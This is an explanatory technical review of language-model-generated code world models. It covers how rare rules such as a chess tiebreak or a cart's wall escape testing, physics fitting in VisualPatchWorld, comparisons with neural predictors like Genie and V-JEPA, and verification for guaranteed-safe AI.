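If none of the recorded games triggers a rule, no learner can recover that rule from those games alone. Two programs that are identical except that only one includes the rule can differ in their predictions only where the rule applies. The recordings contain no such situation, so both programs make the same prediction for every recorded state and action. Any score that depends only on those predictions, such as transition accuracy or the probability of the data, is therefore the same for both and can't identify the correct program.

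The argument doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it applies to neural predictors and to any future language model. A language model that has read about many board games might still guess the tiebreak correctly because such rules are common, but the recordings wouldn't support that guess over any other. Only the written rules or general knowledge can determine whether the game has a tiebreak. Many learners favour shorter programs, which would lead them to the version without the tiebreak.

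### Fifty-four examples of the tiebreak

If the recordings do show the rule, a learner could in principle find it. Aguilar Martín therefore gave the language models examples of the tiebreak while still leaving it out of the written rules:

- With 54 examples from real games and 12 rounds of repair, the programs reached 95.9 percent accuracy but never included the tiebreak. The smaller model's program scored 35 percent against the true rules and the larger model's scored 42 percent.
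- With 120 examples from artificial positions, the larger model's accuracy collapsed to 0.4 percent. The positions could never arise in a real game, and in trying to fit them the model broke rules that it had already written correctly.
- When the prompt stated the tiebreak in words, the smaller model wrote it correctly at the first attempt, and the program scored 53 percent.

Each result comes from a single program and about 40 games, so the scores are rough. The code clearly lacks the tiebreak, however. In a larger experiment, two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote 120 programs from up to 200 games each, with fresh games in every repair round, and none of those programs contained the tiebreak either.

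Aguilar Martín then found a fault in the experiment. The error messages stopped after 200 characters and never showed the correct result. The prompt listed only the first 30 transitions, and the tiebreak can't occur until a game reaches move 100, so the language models had seen almost none of the evidence. With full error messages, they wrote 12 more programs, and all 12 still lacked the tiebreak. Nine got almost everything else right, with an accuracy of about 99.9 percent. These 12 programs are better evidence than the 120 before them, and the same fault may have weakened the earlier repair attempts.

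Two other language models also left out the tiebreak, Qwen3-Coder in all three of its programs and Claude Sonnet in both of its trials. In one trial, Claude Sonnet considered the positions that its program got wrong and concluded that calling them draws "already matched the specification". This suggests that the models may be able to infer the rule but give more weight to the written rules than to the data. A natural next test would be to warn the models in the prompt that the rules might be incomplete. Newer models may do better, since coding agents now work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them.

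### Beacon

In Beacon, the game with the wrong inference function, each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns making eight moves each, and every move is a 0 or a 1. A player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, a player of type 1 must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a player who makes a mistake loses immediately. In a final round, each player guesses the other's type. The moves have already revealed both types, so two competent players guess correctly and draw.

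Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that is correct until the final round, when it reports the opposite type. A random player makes all eight moves correctly with probability 1/256, so both players survive in one game out of 65,536. The acceptance test made 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games and never reached the final round. The planner using this function lost all 1,200 of its games, while planners using the correct function drew all of theirs.

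Running more random games is a poor remedy, since it takes about 196,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of reaching the final round. One skilled game is enough. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true rules, the test found four errors in 8,190 checks and rejected the function. A search of the game tree that tried the deepest positions first found the error after 17 positions. Such a search is easy in Beacon because every wrong move ends the game, but in most games the number of positions grows exponentially with depth.

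Both methods need the true rules. If a planner had played the skilled game using the program under test, errors in the program could have led the planner to avoid the positions that expose those errors.

No language model generated the faulty function, and Beacon is artificial, so the example shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. The problem doesn't arise in Leduc poker, where random play reached all 1,259 decision points that a skilled planner reached. The deepest positions in poker come from repeated raising, which good players avoid. The danger is in tasks where an agent needs skill to keep going, as in Beacon. Flying an aircraft is similar, since random control inputs would rarely keep it in the air long enough to attempt a landing.

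A test that checks only transitions may also miss errors in what players can see. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the prompt left out which square was hidden, the program still had a transition accuracy of 100 percent, but only 2 percent of its observations were right.

### A cart that drives into a wall

All of these games have discrete moves. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, repeated the study with simple physical systems, in which positions and speeds vary continuously. In the main example, a cart moves along a line. There is a small reward to the left of the start and a large one far to the right, behind a wall that stops the cart. The program under test has the correct equations of motion but omits the wall.

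The planner looks 40 steps ahead. The program predicts that driving right will earn 8.3 points over those steps and driving left will earn 5.7, so the planner drives right. The cart hits the wall and stops. The planner repeats the calculation from the new position and keeps pushing right until the episode ends. With the wall at position 8, it earns 0.02 points on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner whose model includes the wall. Its normalised return, the measure Dainese and colleagues used for GIF-MCTS, is −0.03. A negative value means that the planner did worse than random actions on average. A few lucky runs raised the average for random actions, and the planner beat them in 86 of 100 paired episodes.

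Random driving reaches this wall in about 1 percent of runs. The formula predicts that a test of 40 random runs has a 66 percent chance of accepting the program that omits the wall. In 300 such tests, 67 percent accepted it.

The same test rejected every program that had twice the correct drag, even though this error did not hurt planning. The test allowed predictions to be off by 0.01, but the chance of detecting the missing wall was about the same for tolerances from a billionth up to 0.3. The error at the wall is far larger than any of these tolerances, so detection depends only on whether a test run reaches the wall.

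### One-dimensional walls and two-dimensional patches

GPT-5.4 then wrote programs for the cart, and for a pendulum with a hard stop, from equations that left out the wall or the stop. In the main experiments, 20 sets of recordings for the cart and 15 for the pendulum contained no collision. With every one of these sets, the program passed the test and the planner got stuck.

When the recordings did contain a collision, the language model usually found the rule, unlike with the chess tiebreak. It wrote it correctly in 105 of 111 programs, often as a single line:

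```python
if x2 >= 8.0: return [8.0, 0.0]
```

Many of the 111 programs share the same recordings. Counting each set of recordings once per system gives 56 cases, and every attempt was right in 50 of them. The written equations were incomplete here too, so the language model did depart from them. A collision at exactly 8.0 that sets the speed to exactly 0 may be easier to notice than a change in who wins a board game.

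Two of the six failures were narrow patches that described only the recorded collisions, and the test rejected them. The other four programs contained the pendulum's correct stop and an invented one on the opposite side. The recordings included no data from that side, so testing against them couldn't reveal the error. Three of the four also passed a test on 40 new runs and another on 100 more. Aguilar Martín found the invented stops by comparing the programs with the true system on a dense grid of states and actions.

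The language models failed completely in two dimensions, where a point moves across a plane with two circular sticky patches and freezes when it touches one. GPT-5.4 wrote 156 programs from recordings that included at least one contact, and none described the sticky region correctly. About half of those in the main experiment replaced the circle with a straight line and treated everything beyond it as sticky. Using square patches, prompting for the region's shape, and tripling the repair budget made no difference.

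Two further experiments show that the model needed to be given the centres of the patches. It found the radius exactly in 20 of 20 attempts when the prompt stated that the patches were circles and gave their centres, but in none of 20 when the prompt said only that they were circles. A standard least-squares fit, which takes about three lines of code, recovered the centre and the radius from 12 of the same 20 sets of recordings. After Aguilar Martín changed the starting positions so that contacts came from more directions, the fit worked on all 20 sets, while the language model still failed on every one.

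The recordings therefore contained enough information, at least for someone who knew to look for a circle. But the language model had to work out the numbers by reading transitions as text. Aguilar Martín didn't try giving it a tool for fitting. The coding agents on ARC-AGI-3 in effect have one, because they can run Python. So the result may reflect this refinement loop more than what language models can infer.

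This failure was at least visible, because none of the 76 programs in the main experiment passed the test. A program without a working patch rule passed only when the recordings missed both patches.

### Why a missing line of code is easy to hide

An error in a smooth model has to spread. Suppose that the outputs of both the real system and the model change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input. If the two differ by η at some point, the difference can shrink by at most 2*L* for each unit of distance from that point. The difference therefore stays above a tolerance ε at every possible input within a distance of

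$$\frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{2L}$$

Away from the wall, the cart's equations have an *L* of 1.27. The error at the wall is 4.2, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the formula gives a radius of 1.65. For the same error to fit within a radius of 0.1, where a random test is less likely to hit it, the model or the system would need an *L* of about 21, which means a very steep change.

Code isn't subject to this limit. The line `if x2 >= 8.0` changes the prediction abruptly at the wall and has no effect anywhere else. A program without this line is therefore exact everywhere except at the wall, and a test that never reaches the wall won't reveal the error. A smooth model can also miss a real wall despite the limit, because a real wall is itself an abrupt change.

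Aguilar Martín compared code with a linear model fitted to the same recordings. When the runs contained no collisions, the linear model learned the cart's motion almost perfectly and passed the test, but it predicted that the cart would go straight through the wall. When it was fitted to 3,200 transitions that included four collisions, it made the same mistake at the wall, and it failed the test because the collisions distorted its predictions everywhere else. The language model's code predicted the collisions with the wall exactly from the same recordings. A sharp branch therefore makes a missing rule harder to detect but also allows an exact repair.

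The only network in the study had eight hidden units, far fewer than any modern neural predictor, so the result doesn't show that neural networks can't represent walls. A learner that Aguilar Martín designed to search for a threshold in the position matched the code exactly.

### Testing where the planner searches

An error can only affect a planner that asks about it. To see how much it can matter, imagine two matches that use the same random numbers, one with the true model and one with a faulty one. Until the planner first queries the model in the faulty region, it gets the same answers in both matches and makes the same moves. If it never queries that region, the results are identical. If it does, they can differ by at most one full win. It follows that

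$$\text{play cost} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{at least one query in the faulty region during a game})$$

A query here includes any position the planner imagines, even if the game never reaches it. In the chess variant, at least 27.5 percent of skilled games involve such a query, and the measured loss in play of 0.091 is well within the bound. Errors in positions the planner never considers are therefore harmless, and a good test result is weak evidence that the planner will do well if the test covers different positions from the search. For the cart, Aguilar Martín proved that the test of 40 runs rules out large errors in a certain region for all reasonably smooth models, but only 1.9 percent of the misled planner's queries fell in that region.

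After the board-game experiments, Aguilar Martín recommended either testing programs in the situations where the planner will use them or measuring play directly, and also completing the written rules before generating any code. This last step works whenever someone knows the missing rule. For the cart and the pendulum, Aguilar Martín worries less about incomplete rules than about recordings without a collision, because the language model usually worked out the wall or the stop once it had seen a collision. Aguilar Martín also tested several other remedies, which all had drawbacks.

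The easiest check is to test the program on recordings that the refinement loop never used, which needs no further calls to a language model. Of 650 programs that had scored perfectly on their own recordings, 40 failed a new test of the same size. However, this check only increases *N*, the number of recorded runs. For the cart with its wall at position 8, doubling the total from 40 to 80 runs lowers the chance of missing the wall from 63 to 40 percent.

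A different planner can also avoid the false reward. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows its search around the best plans so far, lost almost no reward from using the same faulty programs. Its search rarely included plans that went past the wall, so it didn't find the false reward there. It can miss real rewards for the same reason. On the pendulum, it scored about 16 with the true model, while the original planner scored 20.

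The third option is to watch for wrong predictions during use. After every real step, the software compares the outcome with the program's prediction. If they differ, it marks the predicted position as unreliable and cuts off any later plan that passes through it. One collision was enough to free the cart and the pendulum at every setting. The play cost fell from about 1 to between 0.29 and 0.81 for the cart, and to between 0.11 and 0.21 for the pendulum. Most of the remaining play cost is the time spent driving to the first collision, which this method can't prevent.

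It worked less well with the sticky patches. The software ranks the remaining plans by their distance from the marked positions, and in two dimensions a plan can increase that distance by going either around a patch or straight through it. When the patches were farthest away, 7 of 20 episodes ended with the point stuck at a patch's edge. In one of those episodes, the planner sent the point into the same spot 24 times in a row.

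## Physics and video, and the comparison with neural predictors

A program that omits a wall can still be exact everywhere else. But a language model can also use the wrong mechanism for an entire motion, or describe the motion with the wrong variables, which makes most predictions inaccurate. The clearest evidence comes from the experiments in *VisualPatchWorld*, which cover four simulated tasks. In Two-room, a point must pass through a door in a wall. In Reacher, a flat two-link arm must bring its fingertip to a target. Cube is a pick-and-place task. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position.

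### An arm that moves like a loose point

The researchers re-implemented six methods for writing code world models, including WorldCoder, GIF-MCTS, PoE-World and POMDP Coder, and ran each with three language models. Of the 18 programs for the arm, 17 loaded. All 17 moved the fingertip directly across the plane, as if it were not attached to the arm, and none contained a sine or a cosine.

The real position of the fingertip follows from the angles of the shoulder, θ<sub>1</sub>, and the elbow, θ<sub>2</sub>. With links of length *l*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>2</sub>, it is

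$$x = l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin\theta_1 + l_2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

Each link is 12 centimetres long. When the arm is straight, turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves the fingertip 2.4 centimetres up if the arm points right and 2.4 centimetres down if it points left. A rule that adds a fixed multiple of the action to the fingertip's position can't match both, and the best compromise is to predict no movement. When the researchers fitted a rule of this kind to the recordings, its predicted fingertip barely moved while the real one moved along an arc.

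Such a program can look acceptable one step at a time, because the fingertip moves so little, but it is nearly useless for planning. With a program that predicts no change whatever the action, the planner succeeded in 16.4 percent of episodes, and 13 of the 18 programs did no better. The planner succeeded in 49.6 percent of episodes with the best of the 18, and in 100 percent with the true simulator.

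The names in the data may have contributed. The recordings store the two joint angles as `arm.x` and `arm.y`, which look like coordinates. VisualPatchWorld's prompt includes a warning that such names are generic, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, still wrote a "two-link arm" that used the angles as the coordinates of its base. The re-implementations of the six baselines also omit some of the original parts, such as WorldCoder's optimism constraint, so their scores are better evidence about this way of writing physics than about the methods at their best.

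Planning scores can be misleading here too. On Cube, eight baseline programs produced the same episodes as the program that predicts no change, and still succeeded 69 percent of the time. The planner falls back on a built-in move towards the goal when its world model's predictions don't rank any action above the others.

### Six guesses and a bank of mechanisms

VisualPatchWorld has the language model write only the form of the law and leaves the constants to numerical optimisation:

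1. Propose. In one call, the language model writes six programs that differ in kind, for example with and without momentum. Each has at most 12 named constants.
2. Fit. Ordinary least-squares software adjusts the constants θ so that the program's rollouts stay close to the recorded ones.
3. Select. The system keeps the program with the smallest error over five-step rollouts on held-out episodes.
4. Plan. The planner searches for actions that end near the goal inside the program, carries out the first of them, checks the real state and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

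The fitting step minimises

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\left\lVert \frac{\hat s_{t+j}-s_{t+j}}{\sigma}\right\rVert^2$$

where *ŝ* is the predicted state, *s* the recorded one and *H* the length of the rollout, either one step or five. Dividing by σ, the typical change of each quantity in one step, puts angles and distances on a common scale.

Fitting can't add a mechanism that is missing from all six programs. The researchers therefore had each language model write a bank of 24 general mechanisms before showing it any of the tasks. The bank has two mechanisms for each of 12 textbook topics, such as friction, springs, collisions and chains of joints, and the system adds all 24 to the prompt. The table shows the planner's success rate on the arm, in percent.

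| World model for Reacher | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the six baselines | 36.4 | 49.6 | 16.4 |
| Six fitted guesses | 16.4 | 83.6 | 49.2 |
| With the bank | 84.4 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

Qwen3.5 produced the geometry of the arm without help. In the published example, it set the length of each link to 1.0, about eight times too long, and fitting brought the lengths to within 3 percent of their true values. A made-up constant does little harm when there are enough recordings to fit it. Qwen3-Coder proposed a chain of joints only when it had the bank, and then in three of its six programs.

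The bank seems to be able to help a model even without the relevant formula. When the researchers removed the topic about chains of joints, gpt-oss-120b fell back to 44.0 percent, but Qwen3-Coder stayed at 84.8 percent, apparently because the list of other mechanisms was enough to prompt it to look for real physics. The bank can also mislead a model. On Cube, it lowered the success rate of gpt-oss-120b from 71.6 to 63.2 percent.

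### Contacts, joint limits and walls

None of the single-call programs could plan pushes in PushT. They succeeded in at most 23 percent of episodes, mostly those where the block was already in place. The researchers then added a revision stage. The language model writes general contact solvers and debugs them on artificial scenes, while detectors read shapes and limits from the recordings. The language model then rewrites its program using the solvers and this information. With Qwen3.5, the average success rate in PushT over three runs rose from 12.8 to 92.3 percent.

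*VisualPatchWorld* describes this result as free of human-written physics code. The programs contain none, but people supplied the tests used to judge a solver's physics, and they added the last two of the nine contact tests after diagnosing failures on PushT. Programs built on solvers that passed only the first seven tests reached 53.1 percent, and a solver that passed all nine raised this to 83.1 percent. Identifying how the pusher moves accounted for the rest of the gain.

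Rare events caused trouble here, as they did for Aguilar Martín's cart. Two Reacher programs had the same law and nearly the same constants, but only one stopped the elbow near its limit of about 160 degrees. The program with the stop succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 82.8 percent for the other. The elbow seldom reaches its limit in the recordings, so the stop barely affected the error on held-out data. The revised program with the lowest held-out error also lacked the stop, and it succeeded only 77.2 percent of the time.

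In Two-room, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touch the wall. The three language models wrote 48 candidate programs, with and without the bank, and none modelled the wall. In a test where the agent pushed straight at it, 43 programs predicted every time that the agent would pass through. The other five ignored the wall too. One left the agent where it was, and four moved it towards the goal whatever the action. Two of the 48 treated the door's coordinates as an obstacle and blocked movement near the only crossing. The planner still succeeded in about 94 percent of episodes with the selected programs, even though they give the wrong answer about whether the agent can get through the wall.

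### The same four tasks from pixels

Three neural predictors, LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM, have results on these tasks. Each turns an image into a latent state, a learned list of numbers that summarizes the image, and predicts the next latent state from the action. To compare with them, the researchers fitted VisualPatchWorld's programs to images instead of simulator states, using software that locates the objects in each frame.

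| World model | Two-room | Reacher | Cube | PushT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 87 | 86 | 74 | 96 | 85.8 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 86 | 74 | 84.8 |
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 65 | 78 | 79.5 |
| VisualPatchWorld | 94.8 | 100 | 80 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| True simulator | 100 | 100 | 88 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

VisualPatchWorld's lead comes entirely from the arm task. Averaged over the other three tasks, it scores 83.5 percent, LeWM 85.7 and DINO-WM 86.7. The neural scores come from the LeWM paper, where each network used its own planner, so planners may account for part of any difference. A program with the right mechanism now seems about as good as a network on simple simulated scenes, and better where the mechanism is simple geometry.

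The image-reading software mattered as much as the physics. Its first version got the direction of the elbow's bend wrong in 77 percent of test frames. Using that version, the program succeeded in only 54.8 percent of Reacher episodes, though it had succeeded in all of them when given the correct states. The researchers fixed this by separating the orange fingertip from the yellow links. On Cube, they couldn't get the block's height from colour, so they trained a small neural network on 50 episodes to estimate positions. They also tried a general vision-language model on PushT, which named the objects correctly but had a typical position error of 236 pixels.

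### Dreamer, V-JEPA and Genie

Larger neural predictors can handle scenes that nobody has described as a list of objects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the Dreamer line to a 2018 system by Ha and Schmidhuber with three parts: a network that compresses each frame, a network that forecasts the next compressed frame, and a controller trained on those forecasts. On a task based on the game Doom, a controller trained only on forecasts also worked in the real game. Dreamer trains the compressor and the forecaster together, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber trained them separately.

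V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts a latent representation of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video made its predictions depend on actions, and it could then plan movements for real robot arms without training on the particular task. It still makes many mistakes. It was right 77.3 percent of the time on a test of recognising motions. On a test of anticipating what someone in a kitchen will do next, its five best guesses included the correct action only about 40 percent of the time.

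Genie, from Google DeepMind, generates video that a user can walk around in. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that the model simulates effects such as rain and spilled water without a game engine. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the newest version in October, with sound and real-time interaction, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for subscribers in November. According to *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Genie 4 keeps a scene coherent for up to two minutes, about twice as long as the public version of its predecessor.

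Popular AI (2026) notes in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that Google acknowledges objects and details can drift over time. The newsletter's example is a castle that has an extra tower when the visitor returns. A program would store the number of towers as a value that someone could look up, but a generated video has no such value, so an observer can only compare the pictures.

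### Good orbits without Newton's law

A drifting tower is a visible error, but a network can also predict well and still lack the law that would explain its predictions. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately.

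Newton's law derives the orbits from a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the network had organised its knowledge around this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the forces it predicted. The formulas had no physical meaning and differed between samples of solar systems.

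The orbit predictions can still be accurate. Kepler described the planets' orbits well decades before Newton explained them. But accurate orbit predictions don't guarantee that the network will correctly answer a related question, such as how strongly two planets pull on each other, and we can't read its weights like code to see what it uses in place of the law.

Programs can also succeed at a task when their physics is wrong. In some of VisualPatchWorld's earlier experiments on PushT, the programs used the wrong law for the pusher's motion, and the fitting software compensated by distorting other constants. It set friction as low as −0.13 in one run and shrank the block's mass almost to nothing. These programs still succeeded 80 percent of the time on average. When the researchers supplied the correct law for the pusher, success fell to 52 percent, because the distorted constants no longer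 had an error to cancel out.

An engineer who reads "friction = −0.13" in a program knows at once that something is wrong, whereas Vafa and colleagues had to design an experiment to find out something similar about a network. The program's advantage depends on the constants having names and physical meanings, which were requested in the prompt.

### Comparing code and neural predictors on equal terms

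Few experiments give a generated program and a neural predictor the same task and the same information. VisualPatchWorld fitted its Cube program to about 2,000 transitions from a dataset of about two million frames. But the study doesn't include a neural predictor trained on the same small sample, so it can't show how much more data a network needs. Neither this count nor WorldCoder's 50 actions in Sokoban includes what the language model had already learned.

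*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* directly tests long rollouts on three small worlds, such as a software team's backlog. A language model received the rules in plain English and wrote them as code, and the resulting programs matched hand-written originals exactly on all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When a language model predicted each step directly, it made at least one error in every rollout, with the first at step 2.3 on average. The paper's lead author works at the company behind the framework being tested.

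Li and colleagues describe language models that were trained on recordings from structured text environments and then predicted single steps in them with about 99 percent accuracy. If the errors are independent, 82 percent of 20-step rollouts and 37 percent of 100-step rollouts would be error-free. A correct program avoids this decay, but an incorrect program can also pass the framework's checks. When a small, 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the programs, every program passed the checks, but none handled all the branches in the rules correctly.

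In the same experiments, a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions got every question outside its training range wrong, while the programs got them all right. The result is fair for that network but a poor guide to how Dreamer or V-JEPA would perform. The paper also reports that code solved, without any training, tasks for which those systems need 10,000 to 100,000 steps. It describes this as a difference in scope rather than a contest, because the program's author had the rules. No one has yet compared long rollouts from generated code and a current neural predictor when both learn from the same recordings.

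PoE-World kept its score in Montezuma's Revenge when the researchers changed the map, but PPO, the trained agent it was compared with there, had no world model. For the arm, a program with the right geometry should work with a longer forearm once one constant is changed, whereas a pixel-based network would probably need new data. *VisualPatchWorld* doesn't test this. A program with the loose fingertip would be as wrong about the new arm as about the old one.

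Code is known to run faster than large language models, which Dainese and colleagues found to be at least 10,000 times slower per step. It may not be faster than compact neural predictors, because a graphics processor can run them on thousands of candidate plans at once. *VisualPatchWorld* does not report how its speed compares with that of LeWM.

The four simulated tasks are the only direct comparison of generated programs and neural predictors on raw pixels, and even there people adapted the image-reading software to each task. VisualPatchWorld leaves physical robots and cluttered scenes to future work. No generated program exists to compare with Genie on the open-ended scenes it produces.

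The effort of setting up a new environment is also hard to compare. VisualPatchWorld took one to six calls to the language model and 3 to 10 minutes on an ordinary processor to write and fit the first program. People also spent time on the contact tests, detectors and colour rules, but nobody reported how much. A Genie user only has to describe a new world in words, but cannot control which physical rules it follows.

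### Code keeps the state and a network draws the picture

Several systems now use both. In Genie 4, a language model, Gemini, plans what should happen while the video model draws it. According to Huxiu, if a stove catches fire, Gemini's planning is meant to ensure that smoke follows and the sprinklers come on, rather than the picture changing at random. This may make events more coherent, but both parts are neural networks, so nobody can read the rules in either.

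*Code World Model*, subtitled "Coding Agent as World Brain", represents the world's state and rules in code. When something complicated happens, such as a player assassinating the ruler of a city, a coding agent works out the consequences and writes them into the program. The code then updates positions, collisions and other routine facts without calling the agent. A simple renderer turns the result into a "proxy video", a rough animation that shows where everything is and how the camera moves. A video model fine-tuned on gameplay footage uses this animation to generate the final video.

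Someone checking the world model can read the rules, look up the state and watch the rough animation. The code uses a distance to determine whether a sword blow hits, and a tower that vanishes from the picture still exists in the state. But the video model fills in the fine movement and physical contact, so it could show a blade going through someone whom the code records as unharmed. An agent that sees only the video would then act on false information. So far, in simple worlds, the video appears to follow the animation well when judged by eye.

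In a fictional city, whatever the code decides is true by definition. A driving system has to match a real road, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code WAM*, divide that problem differently. Their system, CodeWAM, uses a program only for the car's own motion. It doesn't generate video, and its program is a specified controller and vehicle model, not necessarily something a language model wrote. For each candidate plan τ, the program computes

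$$u_j = C(\hat x_j, \tau, j\eta), \qquad \hat x_{j+1} = f(\hat x_j, u_j, \eta)$$

The controller *C* reads the car's predicted state *x̂<sub>j</sub>* and chooses the steering and acceleration *u<sub>j</sub>*. The vehicle model *f* then gives the state after a short interval η. If the car is turning left and a plan requires a swerve to the right, the program shows the resulting sway, which a list of target positions would not show.

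CodeWAM uses equations for how the car turns, which a reviewer can check. A neural network estimates everything else from four camera images, including the risk of collision and whether the plan obeys the road rules, so the predictions that matter most for safety come from the network. Chen and colleagues reason that whether a pedestrian crosses depends on intent, and so has to be predicted from data. CodeWAM scored 93.6 out of 100 on a standard driving benchmark, compared with 91.7 for the next-best system in their comparison.

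A planner that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick one that the network has overrated. CodeWAM therefore keeps its default plan unless another one improves the predicted outcome in the scene by more than a margin λ, which Chen and colleagues choose on held-out data. They apply no such margin to the car's own motion, because a program computes it. But that program would also make errors, and repeat them on every run, if its vehicle model had the wrong grip for an icy road. The margin guards against errors of the size seen in the held-out data, so it offers little protection if the network misses a pedestrian in a situation those data don't contain.

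## Model checking, human reading and the demands of guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems that could do serious harm to have a quantitative safety guarantee, which is more than a margin like CodeWAM's. The guarantee should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They use the term "guaranteed-safe AI" for the family of approaches that aim for this.

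### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee comes from three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification inside the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

In the small grid with the locked door, the transition function is the world model. The specification could be that the agent never gets past the door without the key, and a verifier could check all 52 states. The AI system that chooses the actions can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that the system's outputs are safe.

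The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. A program that models the cart but omits the wall fails this requirement, even if it predicts everything else well.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to have fully audited the model, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues put probabilistic programs written by language models at "Level 2, 3 or possibly 4", depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and expect predictive accuracy to be a main challenge.

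One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker, because the accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where nobody can read it. Dalrymple has pursued the agenda through Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

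### One program or a distribution over theories

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, favours a different source for the world model: a neural network that learns to estimate how probable each possible theory of the world is, given the data. In 2025 he developed this idea further as Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

The case for it is that a single program is often confidently wrong. Suppose one theory of the grid says that only the key opens the door, while another says that three bumps open it too. If the recordings never show three bumps, both theories fit the data *D* equally well, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged:

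$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_1)}{P(D \mid T_2)}\cdot\frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}$$

If these are the only two theories and the second started with a probability of 10 percent, its probability is still 10 percent. A system that keeps only the best program would probably drop the second theory. If the door protects people from the agent, the safety argument has to include that 10 percent.

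But the 10 percent is a prior, and someone or something must supply it. Exact Bayesian inference over theories also requires too much computation. The proposed substitute is a generative flow network, a neural network trained to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Its estimates should approach the correct ones as training continues, but at any point it may not yet have proposed the theory about bumping the door. People can test such a network by checking whether it assigns reasonable probabilities to models that scientists already trust. Dalrymple and colleagues put this approach at level 2, or level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

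The practical advantage of generated programs is that an expert can read one today and ordinary software can run the checks described below on it. The two approaches can also be combined, since the theories in the distribution may be programs. Domke did this on a small scale by averaging over 1,024 Stan programs, though one program often received nearly all the weight.

### Programs that run but describe a different game

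The easiest check is whether a program runs and is internally consistent. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, measured how much passing this check establishes. They had five language models turn descriptions of nine small games into formal models, three times per game. They then audited the formal models, checking, among other things, that probabilities added up to 1 and that states and actions were consistent.

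Of the 135 models, 134 passed the audit, but only 28 of these exactly matched the structure of the researchers' reference model. The comparison didn't count differences in naming and covered only three moves ahead. All 135 models passed an automated checklist of required content.

Some mismatches are harmless, such as when a model loses points for splitting one state into two equivalent ones. Others are clearly errors. In a bidding game, Claude Opus 5 used four bid levels where the reference has two, although the description ruled out invented bids. All 27 of Claude's models passed the audit, and one matched its reference exactly. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older language model, matched nine. The researchers had switched off the language models' reasoning, so the newer ones could probably do better with it on.

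In more open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models tended to leave things out instead. Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the world models they wrote. For one scenario, Llama wrote a world model with 8 states when the prompt named India and 16 when it named the United States. With only one sample per prompt, this difference may be partly chance. But many safety measures, such as whether an action can be undone, are calculated from the world model's structure. Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure how much the differences would change a planner's decisions.

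*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* reports that each consistency check raised the programs' accuracy on a set of test questions by 0.24, compared with accepting every program. A wrong program can still pass all the checks.

### Rules about the order of events

A more demanding check tests a program's behaviour against rules about which events must follow which. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on seven processes, including a barbershop, a railway line and a file transfer, in *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*. DEVS, the Discrete Event System Specification, is a standard way of building simulators from components that each have their own state and timing and exchange messages only through declared ports.

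The generated simulator logs events with their times, and scripts check the log against two groups of rules. The first group covers single components, such as whether a service takes as long as the description says. The second covers cause and effect across components, such as whether an effect appears before its cause. Each group counts for half the score, and a run that crashes or produces an invalid log scores zero.

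GPT-5.2's programs scored 0.87 on average. Those from Llama-4-17B ran properly and wrote valid logs in every test but scored only 0.31, so they broke most of the rules.

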